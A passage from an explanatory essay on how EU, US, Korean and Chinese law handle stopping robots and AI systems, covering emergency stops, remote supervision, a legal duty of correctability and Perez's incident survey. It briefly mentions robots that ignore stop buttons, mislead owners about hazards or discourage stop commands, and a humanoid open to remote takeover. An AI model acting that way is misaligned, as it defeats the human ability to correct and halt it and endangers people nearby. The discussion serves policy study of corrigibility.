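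The AI Act's later dates also come with an exemption for older designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that robot afterwards without meeting the new high-risk requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A robot that gets a new AI model every few months may lose this exemption quickly, though it isn't clear which updates count as significant.

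### Emergency stops from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, just over 18 months before the deadline for the AI requirements. It replaces a 2006 directive and keeps much of that directive's approach to stopping machines.

Most machines will need at least one emergency stop device that people can see, recognise and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine, which is also the rule under ISO 13850. The European Union also requires control devices that people can operate "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". Oli's three-button combination would be hard to defend under that wording if it were the robot's only emergency stop.

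The device must stop the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", so a robot may stop slightly more slowly to avoid spilling hot water. The stop may also trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. That phrase could cover a humanoid that kneels before its power goes off, since kneeling makes the stop safer.

A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. That a humanoid falls when someone cuts its power seems a weak argument for using this exception. It is a reason to design a better stop, which the provision on safeguard movements allows.

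Other requirements are harder for a humanoid to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over. An interruption to its power supply must not create a hazard, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. A factory arm can satisfy these rules with brakes and a spring-loaded gripper, but a humanoid whose battery fails in mid-stride will probably break all of them unless it has backup power. The Regulation does accept that current technology may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, in which case the design must come as close as possible. Regulators and courts may have to decide how close is enough for a walking robot.

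The general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stops, also don't apply to movement from place to place (the "travelling function" in the Regulation). Under separate rules on braking and stopping, self-propelled machinery must have a main device that lets its driver slow and stop it, and a fully independent emergency device where safety requires one. The "driver" can be someone guiding the machine by remote control.

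This makes sense for an excavator, whose digging arm and tracks are separate, but less for a humanoid, whose legs move it around, steady its arms and can kick somebody. An autonomous delivery robot raises another problem because it has no driver. If driving is its only dangerous function, a literal reading of the law might not require a red stop button that passers-by can press. The rules for autonomous machines rely on automatic protection instead. The robot must work in an enclosed area, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it.

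The rules for remote-controlled machines match the engineering described earlier quite closely. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no "validation signal" arrives within a set time. The operator in Shaoxing met the first condition once his controller was in the air. The last condition is the heartbeat timeout that the humanoid in Beijing may have lacked.

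EU countries may not stop an exhibitor at a trade fair from displaying a machine that breaks the Regulation, provided that a visible sign says the machine doesn't comply and isn't for sale until it does. The exhibitor still has to protect people during demonstrations. A humanoid robot dancing at a trade fair may therefore not meet the requirements for an emergency stop.

### What a remote supervisor may do

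European Union law requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function lets a person at a distance receive information and alerts from the machine, and order it only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. The supervisor would need another control to have a robot do anything else, such as carry a pot to a different counter.

Where the rule applies, the robot can't operate unless its remote supervisory function is on. Its control system must also carry out its safety functions even when a supervisor gives an order. If the supervisor tells the robot to start and a scanner detects a child, the robot should not start.

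These rules let the supervisor use the permitted orders only when they can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and when its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a robot, but it also applies to the order to stop. Read literally, it would block a remote stop when a camera fails or a safety sensor breaks, which is when the supervisor is most likely to want one. A sensible designer would have the robot stop by itself in both cases, and the separate rules on faults and lost connections support reading the law that way.

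The Regulation defines this supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch the robot all the time. It sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. The supervisor must have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and receive an alert when something dangerous happens or is about to happen. Someone responsible for 40 robots would rely far more on the alerts than on the view, but would receive an alert only if the robot detected the danger.

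### A duty to stay correctable

Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must also be "possible at all times to correct the machinery or related product" so that it remains inherently safe.

This is probably the closest the law comes to corrigibility, but it is narrower. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that tolerates correction and doesn't deceive the people in charge. The European Union requires only that correction be possible. A robot that described hot water as lukewarm could still meet that requirement, because someone who knew the truth could correct it. The duty also covers only safety, so an owner who just prefers the mug lower has no claim under it.

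The wording doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction, or how. "At all times" suggests that a software update from the manufacturer a week later isn't enough. It could require that a person standing next to the robot can change its behaviour immediately, or only that an engineer can always access the system.

The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". The arm that Bajcsy and colleagues built changes its objective while someone is pushing it, so it should qualify. The robot trained with Recap learns in batches, and its model stays fixed while it works. Its manufacturer could argue that the robot doesn't evolve by itself, because engineers retrain it. If authorities accept that argument, these extra rules won't apply to many of the most capable robots.

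Some related duties apply to every machine. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Orseau and Armstrong's training schedule, in which a robot occasionally ignores its button, would therefore not be allowed on a robot sold in Europe. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the robot is learning. This supports the design in which the AI model can read the safety controller's limits but can't change them.

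Manufacturers must also enable the robot to log its safety software versions and data about interventions, and to keep that log for five years. "Intervention" may mean tampering with the software, as it does elsewhere in the Regulation. Self-evolving machines must also record how their safety software reached its decisions and keep those records for one year. Both sets of records are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks for them. These provisions give a family no right to see the records, even to find out why a robot hurt their child.

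### Why a home robot may escape these rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, apart from electrically operated furniture, if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but it is less clear whether it is also a household appliance.

Lawmakers probably had washing machines and food mixers in mind when they set separate rules for household appliances. A humanoid that washes up and vacuums does the work of several appliances, but it can also fall on someone or lift a person out of bed. If it counts as an appliance, the general safety objectives for radio and electrical equipment still apply, but they contain nothing comparable to the detailed rules on emergency stops, supervision and correction. Different rules could even apply to the same model in a private home and a care home,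 because a version sold to care homes isn't intended for domestic use.

This would be a strange result for a machine that works around children without trained staff. Manufacturers could avoid the uncertainty by meeting the machinery requirements anyway. Many might, since a robot sold in both markets would then need only one stop system.

### The United States

American law puts more of the duty on employers who use machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots, so employers and inspectors look to voluntary standards such as R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218.

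OSHA inspectors can't order an employer to switch off a dangerous robot. If the employer refuses to act on an imminent danger, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. Perez cites this law as an example of a law that requires shutdowns to be safe. That principle came from industrial plants, but it also suits a humanoid robot that falls when it loses power. These rules don't protect a family at home, where the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with dangerous products, mostly after companies have begun selling them.

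Companies therefore play a large part in deciding what counts as safe. Shelton (2026), the co-founder and chairman of Agility Robotics, told a Senate subcommittee that safety often lags behind technical ability. He argued for starting in controlled workplaces and developing "industry-led safety standards", and said the industry owes the public a safety argument backed by data. He also described a Chinese humanoid, on sale in the United States for less than $20,000, that attackers could take over remotely, according to security researchers. Shelton was describing a competitor's product, but the example shows a gap. The European rules explicitly require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard.

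A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, also raises the question of protection for employees who report safety concerns. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in federal court in November 2025. He alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about six millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. He said the company dismissed him for raising such concerns. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

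These are allegations in a complaint, and they can't show how often Figure's robots malfunction. The case is about whether the company retaliated against an employee, which a court could decide without deciding whether the robots were safe enough to work near people. Whistleblower protection still matters in a country with few binding rules for robots, because an engineer inside the company may be the only person who has both the test results and a reason to publish them.

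Congress has not passed a general law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026, but Perez reported in October that no bill of this kind had become law. State AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Unusually, California lets local officials clear driverless cars out of an area.

The federal government can sometimes stop an AI system by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. A robot that used one of those models as its planner would have lost its planner, even if the robot itself was working properly. An order to shut down a model in a data centre also affects every robot that depends on it, so each of those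 robots needs a safe way to stop.

### South Korea and China

A South Korean law provides for the "emergency shutdown" of what it calls intelligent information services. Perez notes that the shutdown operates only when a government agency requests it. That could be useful if a faulty update made thousands of robots behave dangerously, since one decision might cover them all, but it can't help someone whose hand is caught in a robot's gripper. A separate Korean law on AI took effect in January 2026.

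China has put more emphasis on technical standards for humanoids and on identity codes for individual robots. A code could have helped the police in Macau find the operator of the robot that frightened a woman there, and it would help investigators trace a model with a repeated fault. But a police officer who looks up the code still needs to reach someone who can stop the robot.

### Forty instruments and 1,213 incidents

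Perez's survey covers 40 laws, guidelines and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop an AI system. None of the AI developers' frameworks it compares, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provides for halting a model that is already running. This matters here because some of these companies also supply models that plan robots' movements.

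The survey covers four questions about each way of stopping a system: what people can physically or technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are easy for the escalator button, but they may involve three companies and a neighbour when a robot has a cloud-based planner, a remote supervisor and an owner who is at work.

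Perez's study of incidents tests how much these gaps matter in practice. It kept 1,213 of about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified the cases independently, following a procedure fixed in advance. If nobody had stopped a system, the models also judged whether a stop had been possible and what was missing.

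In about 80% of the cases, nobody stopped the system. When the harm was physical, people mostly lacked the technical means to do so. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. People stopped systems more often when the systems were more autonomous. Robots may still often lack a technical means of being stopped, because this pattern reflects how often people stopped a system, not what was missing when they didn't.

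Using two models is better than using one, but agreement between them doesn't prove them right. Both used the same reports, which may leave out a failed attempt to press a button, and models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. It is also harder to judge whether someone could have stopped a system than whether anyone did. The 80% figure is therefore easier to trust than the explanation of what was missing.

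If that explanation is broadly right, a law that requires a working stop on each robot will prevent more harm than one that lets officials order a shutdown, because only a stop on the machine has much chance of helping when an injury takes less than a second. Korea's provision addresses officials' authority, while the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses the technical means of stopping a machine.

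### How the European rules meet the six requirements

The Machinery Regulation contains provisions relevant to each of the six requirements for the kitchen robot, although it was not written with that robot in mind.

| Requirement | What the Regulation provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The robot receives the command | A visible stop device within quick reach, and no hazard if a link fails | Whether a shouted "stop" has to work |
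| The person is entitled to give it | Protection against unauthorised use of mobile machines' controls, where necessary | Whether a visitor or child may stop the robot |
| It takes effect in time | A stop as quick as possible without added risks | The longest acceptable delay |
| It ends in a safe state | Nothing the robot holds may fall, and the stop may include safeguard movements | What counts as safe for a robot that has to balance |
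| The robot doesn't work against it | Nothing may prevent a stop once someone has commanded it | A robot that discourages people from giving the command |
| Restart is deliberate | Releasing the emergency stop can't restart the machine | Who has to check the room first |

The rule in the first row requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words and gestures, and to explain what they are about to do. But it is in a section on the operator's comfort and stress, so it is a poor basis for insisting that a robot obey a shout from a parent whose hands are full.

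Another exception lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself after a stoppage if this doesn't create a hazard. This suits a robot that paused to let someone walk past, but it is risky if the person has only moved out of the scanner's view.

The numbers are missing partly by design. EU product law sets the result a manufacturer must achieve and leaves figures such as stopping distances to technical standards. A manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has officially listed for this purpose can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Until listed standards on high-risk AI exist for machinery, manufacturers may use those for the AI Act instead. Neither kind will limit how far a humanoid may travel before it stops, or how often it may fall, unless the committees write those limits in. While ISO 25785-1 is still a draft, each company must choose and defend its own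 figures.
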